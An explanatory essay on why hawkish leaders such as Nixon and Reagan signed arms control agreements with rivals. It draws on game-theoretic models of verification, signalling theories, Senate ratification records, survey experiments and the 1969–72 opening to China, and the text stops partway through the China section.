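# Why hawkish governments have sometimes signed arms control agreements with rivals, and whether the same could happen with frontier AI

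## Hawks, arms control and the puzzle

Arms control is any agreement between rivals that limits weapons, their testing, their deployment or how forces behave. It is much older than the Cold War nuclear treaties people tend to associate it with. In *Enemies in Agreement*, the political scientist Jane Vaynman counts about 225 agreements since 1713, which makes them only a little more common than wars between states.

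Leaders who had built their careers on distrusting the other side signed some of the best-known arms control agreements. Richard Nixon rose in American politics as an anti-communist, but in 1972 he visited communist China and signed an agreement with Moscow that set the first limits on long-range nuclear missiles. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", but in December 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

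This is puzzling because such an agreement helps a government only if its rival keeps it, and these hawks expected the rival to cheat. In Reagan's case, this was his administration's official position. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes how the administration challenged Moscow in 1983 over a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, whose location broke the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on missile defences. Soviet officials answered that the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The dispute was still unresolved when Reagan signed the INF Treaty.

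Such leaders are usually called hawks. A hawk cares more about military strength and advantage over a rival than about savings or goodwill, and expects the rival to exploit restraint. A dove gives more weight to the costs of arming and is readier to accept limits. These are matters of degree, and people change. Reagan, for example, was readier to accept limits in 1987 than in 1983. The labels also fit institutions, such as a navy or a defence ministry, and whole governments, though a hawkish government usually includes some doves and a dovish one some hawks. Vaynman recounts that when Reagan's senior officials met him in September 1987, they were still arguing about how strict the checks in the INF Treaty should be and whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate.

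The most famous cases differ in kind. Nixon's opening to China changed how two hostile governments dealt with each other but limited no weapons. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 regulated how American and Soviet ships and aircraft behaved when they met, but left the size of both navies alone. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced the ABM Treaty and a five-year freeze on long-range missile launchers. Both limited weapons, but each side checked compliance from outside the other's territory. Only the INF Treaty included inspections, and the Carnegie Endowment (2007) notes that it was the first treaty in American history to put US inspectors on Soviet soil and Soviet inspectors on American soil. A hawkish leader's agreement with a rival is therefore rather weak evidence that the same leader would accept a limit on his own weapons.

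After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union led opposing alliances in a divided Europe, and by the 1960s each had enough nuclear weapons to devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike. Crises over Berlin and then over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 brought them close to war. The two powers then signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and SALT I in 1972. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that these agreements served their shared interest in keeping the bomb away from West Germany and other states and preserving their own dominance. China, which tested a bomb in 1964, was not part of the arrangement and by the end of the decade was an enemy of both. American presidents kept building new weapons, partly to persuade sceptical hawks at home that the country could still defend its interests under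 the treaties. Relations between Washington and Moscow eased in the early 1970s, worsened again around 1980 and improved after Gorbachev took power in 1985.

### What an agreement can be for

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin proposed the standard definition of arms control in 1961. It covers any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, makes it less violent if it comes, or lowers the cost of preparing for it. A deal may therefore aim at fewer weapons, fewer accidents or smaller budgets, and achieving one of these may not help with the others.

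Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, adds advantage to the aims of arms control, though talk of cooperation tends to obscure it. A government that blames war on aggressive states more than on weapons will want an agreement that restrains the aggressive state and keeps its own side ahead. The naval treaties of the 1920s limited Japan to six tons of warship for every ten allowed to Britain or the United States. Maurer finds that successful agreements have usually served several purposes, so people who disagree about why they want a limit can still vote for the same one.

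Advantage explains part of the puzzle. Podvig and Woolf explain more of it by pointing out that several Cold War treaties merely ratified forces that the two sides would probably have chosen anyway. Before the ABM Treaty, the US Senate had nearly voted to stop funding missile defences, and the Soviet Union had already cut back its own programme. Hawks concede little when they give up something they were about to lose. But this cannot be the whole answer, because the INF Treaty eliminated missiles that both sides had recently deployed.

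### Why a deal that both sides want can fail

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose without knowing what the other will do. Researchers at RAND, an American defence research institute, first studied it for its bearing on the nuclear arms race, according to E-International Relations. Suppose countries A and B can each restrain themselves or arm. The first figure in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B. The figures are illustrative, and only their ranking matters in the basic game.

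| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. A does better by arming either way, and the same is true for B, so both arm and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Econlib's *Prisoners' Dilemma* gives arms races between superpowers as a leading example of this dilemma. A country may arm out of greed (4 is more than 3) or fear (2 is more than 1). Fear alone is enough, because a country with no wish to get ahead will still arm if it expects the other to.

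Checking for secret arming changes the payoffs. Let p be the chance that the other side discovers the arming early enough to arm in response. A country that cheats gets 2 if this happens and 4 if it does not, for an average of 4 − 2p. Keeping the deal gives it 3, so cheating is the worse choice when p is above one half. At p = 0.75, a cheat can expect only 2.5, while the honest country it faces can expect 1.75 instead of 1. Each country then does best to hold back if the other does, but still does best to arm if the other arms. Checks alone therefore do not bring about an agreement, but they make possible one that neither side gains by breaking.

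Hawks will put different numbers in the table. If they think a secret lead would be worth 5 to the rival rather than 4, they can expect the rival to comply only if the chance of discovery is above two thirds. So hawks may be unconvinced by the same satellite monitoring that satisfies doves.

American practice follows this logic fairly closely. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* reports that the United States has considered a treaty verifiable if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, told the Senate in 1988 that the INF Treaty gave him "high confidence, not perfect confidence".

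Hawks reasonably objected that detecting a violation deters cheating only if the other side responds. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, a Cold War paper from a conservative research institute in Washington, argued that Soviet violations had not been deterred and had often mattered militarily. In the table, p lowers the value of cheating only if the other side arms in response. The Krasnoyarsk radar is an awkward example for both hawks and their opponents. American intelligence found it, but Podvig and Woolf judge that it could have added little to Soviet defences, so the United States had little to respond to.

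Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, work the argument out for a rivalry that lasts many rounds. In their model one country may arm secretly and the other watches from outside. A deal without inspections can hold if

δ(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The left side is what a country stands to lose by cheating. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or a war, λ is the chance that one round of secret work produces the new weapon, and τ is the chance that the other country detects work that has not yet succeeded. The right side is the temptation to cheat. W is what the cheating country can expect once armed, V is what it can expect after discovery and punishment, and k is the cost of the work. The factor δ, a little below one, discounts the future. When weapons are slow to build, λ is small, so the temptation almost disappears while the risk of detection remains.

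Battleships fitted this condition well. They took years to build in open shipyards. The naval powers of the 1920s limited them by treaty and relied on spies and newspapers to check compliance. Aircraft did not fit it, because a factory that made civilian planes could switch to bombers. Limits on air forces would have needed inspectors, and the British government did not want inspectors to discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

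Coe and Vaynman's theory centres on that refusal. An inspection thorough enough to expose cheating may also reveal things that help the inspecting side in a war. In the table, if opening its bases lowers the deal's value to each country by 1, the deal is worth no more than the arms race. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic politics, which earlier scholars had treated as the main obstacle to arms control, is an obstacle only because each side refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other side's hawks. If they are right, good enough inspections can win hawks over. This seems true of hawks who fear cheating, but less clearly true of those who want superiority for its own sake, although Coe and Vaynman argue that even they should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible.

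Beliefs about how a rival will behave matter as well as checks. A government that is 90 per cent sure its rival would cheat will generally sign nothing. Vaynman argues that political upheaval in the rival state can move that figure towards 50 per cent, which makes a deal worth the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring. On this view, American uncertainty about Gorbachev probably helped bring about the INF Treaty. Podvig and Woolf report that many experts hold a simpler view, that relations improved first and the treaty followed. The two accounts overlap, but only Vaynman's explains why a government that was warming to its rival would ask for so many inspectors.

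### Three ways of checking

National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts, which it uses to check a treaty without entering the other's territory. The phrase first appeared in the ABM Treaty, according to SIPRI's *Verification*, a study from the Stockholm peace research institute. States would run these systems with or without a treaty, so this kind of checking requires no new access. It works for large, stationary objects. The SALT I freeze covered missiles in fixed silos, which satellites could count. The INF missiles were smaller and travelled on mobile launchers, which could avoid satellite cameras by moving at night.

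On-site inspection is a visit by the other side's inspectors to a declared or suspected site. The term can also cover permanent observation posts and sensors at a factory gate. These measures are possible only if a treaty provides for them.

Reports and meetings are the least intrusive method of verification. The two sides exchange data about their forces and raise complaints in a joint body, which for SALT I was the Standing Consultative Commission. The Incidents at Sea Agreement relied only on reports, meetings and what the crews could see for themselves. The American and Soviet treaties set up no outside judge, so each government decided from its own evidence whether the other had complied. Podvig and Woolf conclude from three later disputes that the outcome often depended on whether leaders still wanted the treaty.

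### Treaties, executive agreements and joint statements

*International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023) describes three forms of agreement that American law distinguishes. A treaty binds the country once two-thirds of the Senate has consented and the president has ratified it. An executive agreement is also binding under international law, but doesn't need that Senate vote. The president may base it on an earlier treaty, his own constitutional powers, or an act of Congress, which needs only ordinary majorities in both houses. By common estimates, executive agreements make up more than 90 per cent of US international agreements. The third form, a joint statement, creates no legal duty. *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character* (Dalton 1994), a State Department memorandum, explains that whether a document is binding depends on the parties' intent, not its title.

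The Cold War cases used all three. The ABM and INF agreements were treaties, while the SALT I freeze was an executive agreement that both houses of Congress approved. The State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* records that the Incidents at Sea Agreement entered into force on 25 May 1972, the day it was signed. The Senate did not vote on it. Nixon's trip to China ended in a joint communiqué.

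Presidents still use the lighter forms of agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists among recent non-binding texts a June 2026 memorandum with Iran and a multinational understanding on the military use of AI. The State Department based both on the president's own authority. But the 1961 Arms Control and Disarmament Act, as amended, generally bars the government from committing itself to militarily significant arms cuts or limits except by treaty or with a further act of Congress, and the Senate has repeatedly insisted on a treaty. Thirty-four senators can block a treaty if all hundred vote, so a president may well need the votes of some who distrust the rival.

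## Why a hawk can win approval that a dove cannot

A president who himself distrusts the rival should find those senators easier to persuade. Americans say that only Nixon could go to China. A president sees intelligence and negotiating records that most senators and nearly all voters never see, so they have to judge an agreement partly by who signed it. A dove wants to spend less on arms whatever the rival does, so he might sign even if he expected the rival to cheat. A hawk would sign only if he thought the deal was safe. People can therefore learn something about the rival from a hawk's signature, but not from a dove's.

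None of these premises is certain. Senators on the defence committees may know nearly as much as the president, and a hawk may sign for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a coming election.

### When voters believe a concession

Cukierman and Tommasi (1995) turned the saying into a formal model in *When Does it Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, published in 1998. They meant it to apply to economic reform as much as foreign policy. Their examples include Carlos Menem, who came from Argentina's populist Peronist party but opened the economy to markets, and Menachem Begin, the hawkish Israeli prime minister who gave up the Sinai peninsula for peace with Egypt.

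In the simpler of the model's two versions, a leader can propose a policy change or keep the current policy, and the public votes on any proposal. The best policy depends on circumstances that only the leader can observe. These circumstances favour a concession to the rival with probability p, a tougher line with the same probability, and neither the rest of the time.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that circumstances favour a concession and a 60% chance that they favour neither a concession nor a harder line. A dove proposes a concession in both cases because he likes concessions anyway. Voters can work out that the chance his proposal is warranted is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6), or one in four, so they vote no even when he is right. A hawk proposes the same concession only when circumstances favour it, so voters can trust him and vote yes.

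This result depends on how biased the leaders are. A hawk must be biased enough to make no concessions in ordinary times, or his proposal would carry no more information than a dove's. He must also be open to persuasion by events, because a hawk who would never concede could never use his credibility. The result also requires p to be below one third. If p is higher, a dove's concession is more likely than not to be warranted, and voters would accept a concession from anyone.

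The other version has two parties and an election. The governing party commits to a policy, voters infer something about the circumstances from it, and the challenger is free to choose its own policy if it wins. A hawkish government that offers a concession gains votes by moving towards the centre, but it also loses some to the dovish challenger because voters conclude that circumstances favour concessions. The gain exceeds the loss if voters think the parties' internal politics shift more than the circumstances do. In that case, Cukierman and Tommasi find that moderate changes usually come from the party that people expect to make them, while extreme changes are more likely to come from the other party. On this reasoning, doves should be able to make small agreements on their own, and hawks should have the advantage in large, rare ones.

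### What a dove has to pay

In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) accept that doves have a credibility gap, but ask what a dove would have to give up to close it. They write that if Hubert Humphrey had beaten Nixon in 1968, he too could have gone to China, "but his ticket would have been more expensive".

Their model gives each American politician the utility

(1 − m) + g·m/(m + n)

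Here m is the share of resources that the country spends on its military, and n is the rival's share. The first term is what remains for everything else. The second is g times the country's share of whatever the two states are competing over, which depends on their relative strength. The politician's hawkishness, g, is how much they care about that share.

Suppose both countries stand at 0.2 and a treaty would cut both to 0.1. If the rival complies, relative strength stays the same and everyone gains 0.1. If the rival cheats and stays at 0.2, the signer's share falls from a half to a third, so the change in utility is 0.1 − g/6.

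| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Dove (g = 0.4) | +0.10 | +0.03 |
| Hawk (g = 1) | +0.10 | −0.07 |

The dove gains whether or not the rival cheats, because he values the savings more than the lost strength. These round numbers only illustrate the formula, since the proofs by Kreps and colleagues assume that g is more than four times the rival's effort. The pattern still holds under that assumption if the signer starts out stronger. For example, if the signer's effort is 0.3, the rival's is 0.2, and the agreement cuts each by 0.1, a president with g = 0.9 still gains 0.01 when the rival cheats, while one with g = 1.5 loses 0.05.

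In the first example, suppose the senator with the deciding vote has a g of 1 and puts the chance of compliance at 30 per cent. He needs a chance above 40 per cent to support the treaty, so on his own estimate he would vote no. A dove who would sign in any case gives him no reason to change that estimate, and he still votes no. But if a hawk brings him the same text, he concludes that the rival will comply and votes yes.

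The president in this model knows for certain whether the rival will comply. Real presidents don't, so a hawk's signature is better read as evidence of what he believes, which is only as reliable as his information.

The most hawkish president in the model signs no treaty, because he will not make the smallest cut that the rival would accept. Moderate hawks, centrists and moderate doves can all get treaties approved without help. Only a president who would have cut forces without a treaty lacks the credibility to do this.

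A dovish president needs the endorsement of a senator who specialises in defence and has the same information as the president. These specialists tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues. If the president proposes cuts modest enough for the specialist to endorse, the Senate will approve them. If he proposes deeper cuts, he risks rejection. The Senate must sometimes reject even a good treaty, because a dove who was sure of approval would also propose bad ones.

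The president can solve this problem by offering the specialist concessions in return for his endorsement. Other senators can believe the endorsement even if they know he received something for it, because the size of the concessions is evidence of whether the treaty is safe. Suppose the specialist has a g of 1.5 and belongs to the opposing party, so that denying the president a victory is worth 0.2 to him. In the example with equal forces, he gains 0.1 from the treaty if the rival complies and loses 0.15 if it cheats. He therefore needs concessions worth 0.1 to endorse a safe treaty and 0.35 to endorse an unsafe one. When his colleagues see him settle for 0.1, they can infer that the treaty is safe.

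Kreps and colleagues expect this payment, the ratification premium, to take the form of military spending that the treaty doesn't cover, because a senator who endorsed the treaty in exchange for a new highway could hardly claim that his endorsement was based on national security. Part of the treaty's savings then goes into other weapons. A strong dove may even end up with more total military effort than a moderate dove, although his treaty makes deeper cuts.

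### Fifteen agreements

Kreps and colleagues list fifteen major arms control agreements that the United States has signed with the Soviet Union or Russia since 1945, some of them alongside other countries. Republican presidents signed nine and Democrats six. The percentages are shares of the senators in each party who voted.

| Agreement | Signed | President | Senate vote | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
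|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Kennedy (D) | 80–19 | 83% | 76% |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | Johnson (D) | 88–0 | 100% | 100% |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | Johnson (D) | 83–15 | 88% | 80% |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | Nixon (R) | 88–2 | 98% | 98% |
| SALT I freeze | 1972 | Nixon (R) | 88–2 | 96% | 100% |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974 | Nixon (R) | 98–0 | 100% | 100% |
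| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | 1976 | Ford (R) | 98–0 | 100% | 100% |
| SALT II | 1979 | Carter (D) | Withdrawn | – | – |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | Reagan (R) | 93–5 | 98% | 91% |
| Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty | 1990 | G. H. W. Bush (R) | 90–4 | 100% | 90% |
| START I | 1991 | G. H. W. Bush (R) | 93–6 | 98% | 88% |
| START II | 1993 | G. H. W. Bush (R) | 87–4 | 100% | 91% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1996 | Clinton (D) | 48–51, rejected | 100% | 7% |
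| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) | 2002 | G. W. Bush (R) | 95–0 | 100% | 100% |
| New START | 2010 | Obama (D) | 71–26 | 90% | 32% |

The Senate approved all nine agreements signed by Republican presidents and four of the six signed by Democrats. This difference proves little, because with so few cases both failures would fall to Democrats about one time in seven even if the president's party made no difference. The margins differ more, with an average of fewer than three senators voting against a Republican president's agreement and about 22 against a Democrat's. Republican presidents' agreements were not always approved quickly, however. The Senate did not vote on the nuclear test treaties of 1974 and 1976 until 1990.

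A simpler explanation fits these figures too. Democratic senators supported nearly every agreement, whichever president had signed it. Republican senators supported agreements signed by Republican presidents, and in the 1960s at least three-quarters of them also supported those signed by Democratic presidents. That support had collapsed by the Comprehensive Test Ban vote in 1999. A Republican president may win votes from his own party because its senators are loyal to him, and from Democrats because they believe in arms control, without anyone having learned anything about Moscow. Kreps and colleagues concede that they cannot distinguish the two explanations, because a senator who wants the president to fail behaves like a more hawkish senator who does not. Under either explanation, the premium rises as the parties move apart, and Democratic presidents have more reason to use executive agreements.

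### Carter, Bush and Obama

Case histories give a better test, because they can show whether doves had to make concessions to win approval. Nixon made some concessions for SALT I, when the military chiefs asked for a new submarine and bomber. But his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, later described these as steps the administration was "determined to do anyway".

Jimmy Carter needed a hawk to vouch for SALT II, which he signed in June 1979 and which was broader than SALT I. He had promised in his inaugural address to work towards eliminating nuclear weapons, and he had cancelled the B-1, the bomber that Nixon's military chiefs had been promised. Henry Jackson, the leading hawk among Senate Democrats, compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, wanted to be president and came out against it within weeks. That left Sam Nunn,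 a conservative Georgia Democrat whom other senators trusted on military matters.

Nunn wanted a larger defence budget in return for supporting the treaty. Carter had asked for an increase of 3 per cent after inflation, and Nunn and two colleagues wanted 4 to 5 per cent. Carter resisted in public, gave some ground in October and announced about 4 per cent on 12 December. In the meantime, the discovery of a Soviet brigade in Cuba had made senators doubt both Soviet intentions and American intelligence. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee still approved the treaty by nine votes to six in November, but Carter withdrew it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December.

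Kreps and colleagues read this as a near miss, and cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell's judgement that the full Senate would have approved the treaty in the second half of August. That is a guess, since the Senate never voted, and the invasion might well have stopped a hawk's treaty too. But the search for an endorser took months when delay was most dangerous for Carter, so part of his disadvantage as a dove was lost time.

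The two treaties from after the Cold War make a closer comparison, since their terms were similar. George W. Bush signed SORT in 2002 after five months of negotiation. It committed the United States and Russia to cut their deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each within a decade. SORT had no inspections and relied on those of START I, which were due to end before that deadline. John Kerry, a Democratic senator, called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered". The Senate voted 50 to 45 against his attempt to strengthen the checks, then approved the treaty unanimously.

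Barack Obama's New START, which expired in February 2026, lowered the limit to 1,550 warheads and set up a new inspection system. Obama wanted a world without nuclear weapons, and Senator Jeff Sessions, a Republican, argued that a president who believed in that goal could not negotiate effectively. Obama needed at least nine Republican votes in the Senate. His officials had some thirty exchanges with Senator Jon Kyl, whose Republican colleagues had in effect authorised him to bargain for them. Obama offered $80 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons, and raised this to about $85 billion after Republicans gained seats in the 2010 elections. Kyl still refused to support the treaty. But Republican senator Bob Corker and several former Republican secretaries of state endorsed it, and the Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26.

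Obama agreed that the arsenal needed some modernisation, so only the part of the $85 billion beyond what he would have spent anyway counts as a premium for the treaty. The president's reputation was also only one of the differences from 2002, since Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008 and the new inspection rules gave senators more to examine. Even so, Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, told Kreps that Bush could have asked senators to trust him, whereas they did not trust Obama to have got the best deal available.

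The treaty with the weaker checks passed more easily, which counts against the idea that hawks reassure people because they insist on safe agreements. Senators seem to have accepted Bush's reputation and the good relations with Russia at the time in place of verification, so a hawk's advantage may help him pass a weak agreement as well as a strong one.

### What survey experiments have found

Another weakness of the historical record is that leaders choose when to make peace overtures. If doves make them only when they expect a warm reception, their record will overstate their chances of success. Researchers avoid this problem in survey experiments by giving randomly chosen groups the same story with one detail changed, such as the leader's reputation.

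In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) used such experiments to test the saying about Nixon and found that hawks are better placed at home than doves to start reconciling with an enemy. According to PoliSciData's short summary of the results, *New Experiments Reveal Hawkdom's Surprising Domestic Edge in Foreign Policy*, voters trust a hawk's overture more than a dove's, and the hawk has the advantage whether the effort succeeds or fails, which would make trying less politically risky for a hawk.

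But an agreement needs two governments, and the other government also knows a hawk's reputation. In April and May 2021, 4,575 American adults took part in two experiments that tested reactions to a foreign leader. They read about a hypothetical Russian president in 2027 who closes military bases in the Arctic and hopes for better relations. Half read that he was known for favouring military solutions, and the other half that he was known for favouring diplomacy. They then said whether the United States should close bases in return.

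In the experiment with 2,186 people, the United States began with nine Arctic bases and Russia with seven. When Russia closed one base, about 30 per cent of participants wanted to respond in kind if Russia's leader was a hawk, and 16 percentage points more did if the leader was a dove. Participants were also 31 points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace. The researchers had expected a larger gesture to narrow the gap in support for responding in kind. When Russia closed five bases the gap was 12 points, but the drop from 16 was too small to distinguish from chance.

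The other 2,389 people read that Russia had nine bases and the United States seven. When Russia closed only one, about 17 per cent wanted to respond to the hawk, and barely more wanted to respond to the dove. They believed the dove was sincere but did not want the United States to fall further behind. When Russia closed seven bases, overall support rose from 18 to 44 per cent, and support was 6 points higher for the dove than for the hawk. In this case, the military balance mattered more than the leader's reputation.

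The participants were ordinary Americans reacting to an invented story about unilateral Russian gestures made without a treaty. A foreign hawk's sincerity should matter less if inspectors can check what he does. Still, the results suggest that the best pairing may be a hawk in the country where approval is hard to get and a dove in the other, which roughly describes Reagan and Gorbachev. Two hawks could each win approval at home but fail to convince each other.

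### Doubts about the hawk's advantage

Doves may also get better terms from rivals. Clare (2014), in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation*, argues that a rival will concede more to a dove who faces a hawkish opposition at home, because it would rather make concessions than see a hawk replace him. The dove could then offer sceptical senators a better treaty instead of buying their support. Kreps and colleagues accept that this can happen but point out that nothing stops a senator from asking for more once the treaty is signed, and Obama's experience with Kyl supports them.

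This does not mean that a dove should pretend to be a hawk. *No Love for Doves?* (2017) reports experimental evidence against the popular advice that Democrats would win votes by sounding tougher. In its experiments, invented candidates took hawkish or dovish positions on a real threat.

Other researchers doubt that leaders often act against type. Kreps and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They cite findings by the political scientist Miroslav Nincic and by Clare that leaders mostly behave as their ideology would suggest. They also cite a 2017 manuscript by Joshua Kertzer, Deborah Brooks and Stephen Brooks for a sceptical view of the whole idea.

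If hawks regularly sign agreements, people should stop thinking of them as hawks, and their signatures should stop reassuring anyone. Cukierman and Tommasi answer that the circumstances that make a hawk concede are rare, but Republican presidents signed nine of the fifteen agreements. Kreps and colleagues argue instead that voters notice a treaty but overlook the military spending that helped secure it, so a dove keeps his dovish image however much he spends. This explains why voters still see doves as dovish better than it explains why they still see a party that has signed most of the treaties as hawkish.

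Part of the problem is that nobody measures hawkishness very well. *Hawkish leaders and foreign policy* (2025) notes that very few studies have examined the concept empirically, although scholars and journalists use the word constantly. Kreps and colleagues use politicians' votes to place them on a general left-to-right scale. On this scale Nunn, the hawk whose support Carter badly needed, is slightly more dovish than the senator who would have cast the deciding vote.

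The theory also assumes that someone at home can reject the leader's policy. Cukierman and Tommasi extend it from elections to countries where a policy needs the approval of powerful interest groups, and they count Egypt's president Anwar Sadat as a hawk. But the experiments tested American voters and the treaty record covers American senators, so there is much less evidence that hawks have an advantage in states without competitive elections.

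## Nixon's opening to China, 1969 to 1972

When Nixon became president in January 1969, the United States did not recognise the People's Republic of China. It treated Chiang Kai-shek's Republic of China as the government of the whole country and had a defence treaty with Chiang's government. That government had held little more than Taiwan since losing the civil war in 1949.

Nixon had supported Chiang for most of his career. The historian Nancy Bernkopf Tucker recounts that a public relations firm with a large Republic of China account helped his 1950 Senate campaign, and that in 1960 he promised to veto any attempt to give Taiwan's seat at the United Nations to Beijing. But in 1965, in a Taipei hotel room that both men knew Chiang's government had bugged, he told an American diplomat that Chiang would never retake the mainland and that Washington would have to improve relations with Beijing.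 Two years later Nixon argued in *Foreign Affairs* for ending China's "angry isolation", but many of Taiwan's American supporters still did not realize that his position had changed.

### Signals and secret messages

China and the Soviet Union had been allies in the 1950s, but in March 1969 their troops fought on the border. According to an American briefing paper in the Ford Presidential Library, the clashes that year brought the two countries to the verge of open warfare.

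Nixon had already told his staff to encourage speculation that he wanted better relations with Beijing, according to the State Department's summary of its published records. He followed this with small steps in 1969. He relaxed some economic controls, agreed to let travel restrictions lapse, limited spy flights over the mainland and ended the US Navy's patrol of the Taiwan Strait, despite vigorous protests from Taiwan. The Johnson administration had rejected many of the trade and travel measures in its final year.

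American and Chinese ambassadors had been meeting on and off since the 1950s, most recently in Warsaw. At the meeting on 20 February 1970, the Chinese invited Washington to send an envoy to Beijing. The State Department wanted to move slowly, while Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted high-level talks without preconditions. Then American troops invaded Cambodia, and Beijing called off the next meetings. Nixon let the Warsaw talks lapse and turned to Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, who had offered to carry messages. In October 1970 he asked Yahya to tell the Chinese that he would send a secret envoy, and the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, replied in December that an envoy would be welcome. In April 1971 China invited the American table tennis team to visit, and later that month the Pakistani ambassador delivered an invitation for Kissinger, the secretary of state or Nixon to visit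 Beijing. Kissinger secretly visited Beijing from 9 to 11 July, and on 15 July Nixon announced that he would go too.

Until then, officials at the State and Defense Departments and the CIA had kept writing studies of China policy without knowing about the secret messages. One of the most contentious issues was whether to withdraw some American forces from Taiwan, which the Defense Department resisted. In August the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked to take part in the discussions, and Kissinger politely refused. Nixon's reputation may have reassured the hawks in his own government, but he kept them out of the discussions rather than rely on it.

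### What Beijing wanted

In the spring of 1969 Mao Zedong asked four marshals of the Chinese army to study the international situation. All four had come under attack in the Cultural Revolution, the violent campaign Mao had launched in 1966 against supposed enemies of the revolution. But the Wilson Center's *New Evidence on Sino-Soviet Rapprochement* notes that they still had a reputation for practical judgement. Mao had shown some interest in Washington in January, before the border fighting, when he ordered the publication of Nixon's inaugural address, which hinted at better relations with all countries.

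The marshals met six times for a total of 19 hours. Their first report, *A Preliminary Evaluation of the War Situation* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 1969), dated 11 July, judged that neither superpower was likely to start a large war against China in the foreseeable future, but that the Soviet Union was the more serious threat. By 17 September the marshals were more worried. *Our Views about the Current Situation* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 1969) said that Soviet leaders intended to attack but could not make a final decision, largely because they were unsure what the United States would do. Moscow's fear that China and the United States might join forces made an attack harder to launch. The marshals therefore advised responding positively to the American offer of new ambassadorial talks "when the timing is proper".

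Beijing could gain this kind of protection without a promise from Washington, as long as Moscow suspected that one existed. A televised visit by an American president could therefore give Beijing much of what it wanted, whatever the two sides put in writing at the end.

One of the four, Chen (1969), went further on his own in *Further Thoughts by Marshal Chen Yi on Sino-American Relations*. He proposed talks between ministers or even higher officials, with no preconditions, which he suggested could gradually settle the Taiwan question. He called these ideas "wild". Chen was still foreign minister in name, but critics had repeatedly accused him of "rightist tendencies", and it is hard to imagine him making such an offer to the Americans on his own authority.

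Mao could open relations with the United States because he had spent years denouncing the Soviet leaders as "revisionists" who had betrayed the revolution, so nobody in China could easily accuse him of being soft on capitalism. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation between Chairman Mao Zedong and President Richard Nixon* (1972) records Mao saying that he liked rightists and was "comparatively happy" when they came to power. Nixon answered that in America "those on the right can do what those on the left talk about". Mao also joked that people like him "sound a lot of big cannons", meaning slogans about uniting the world to defeat imperialism.

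Mao still faced some opposition. He told Nixon that a "reactionary group" had opposed contact with the Americans and had fled abroad by plane. He meant Lin Biao, his chosen successor, who had died in a plane crash in Mongolia in September 1971. Mao's account of his dead rival's views may well have been self-serving. Mao's power after years of purges explains his freedom to change course at least as well as his reputation does. His case is therefore weak evidence that hawks have an advantage in countries without competitive elections.

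### What Washington wanted

Nixon hoped to contain a potential nuclear threat from China and to open another front in the Cold War against Moscow, according to Burr's (2002) introduction to the declassified records. Kissinger came to the subject later than Nixon. According to Tucker, Kissinger believed that the United States could have better relations with both communist powers than they had with each other, and could play one against the other.

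The Soviet threat that brought China and the United States together was real. But the State Department concludes that few American officials expected a major war between China and the Soviet Union, and that by early 1971 the United States was overstating the danger to encourage Beijing to seek closer ties with Washington.

Nixon's other aim was to get help in ending the Vietnam War on acceptable terms, but the opening achieved very little there. Kissinger predicted in October 1971 that Beijing would be helpful "within limits", and during 1972 he repeatedly asked the Chinese to press North Vietnam to accept a ceasefire, but they avoided committing themselves. When Washington asked them to help prevent the possible execution of American prisoners, they replied that their position was "total non-interference". They did react with restraint when Nixon mined North Vietnam's harbours that May.

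Nixon and Kissinger did not have to think well of the Chinese government to pursue the opening. In a taped conversation just before the trip, Kissinger told Nixon that the Chinese were "just as dangerous" as the Russians, and more dangerous in the long run.

### Winning over another hawk

The survey experiments on a hypothetical Russian president suggested that foreigners doubt a hawk's sincerity. Nixon and Kissinger dealt with that doubt by giving Beijing things it could use.

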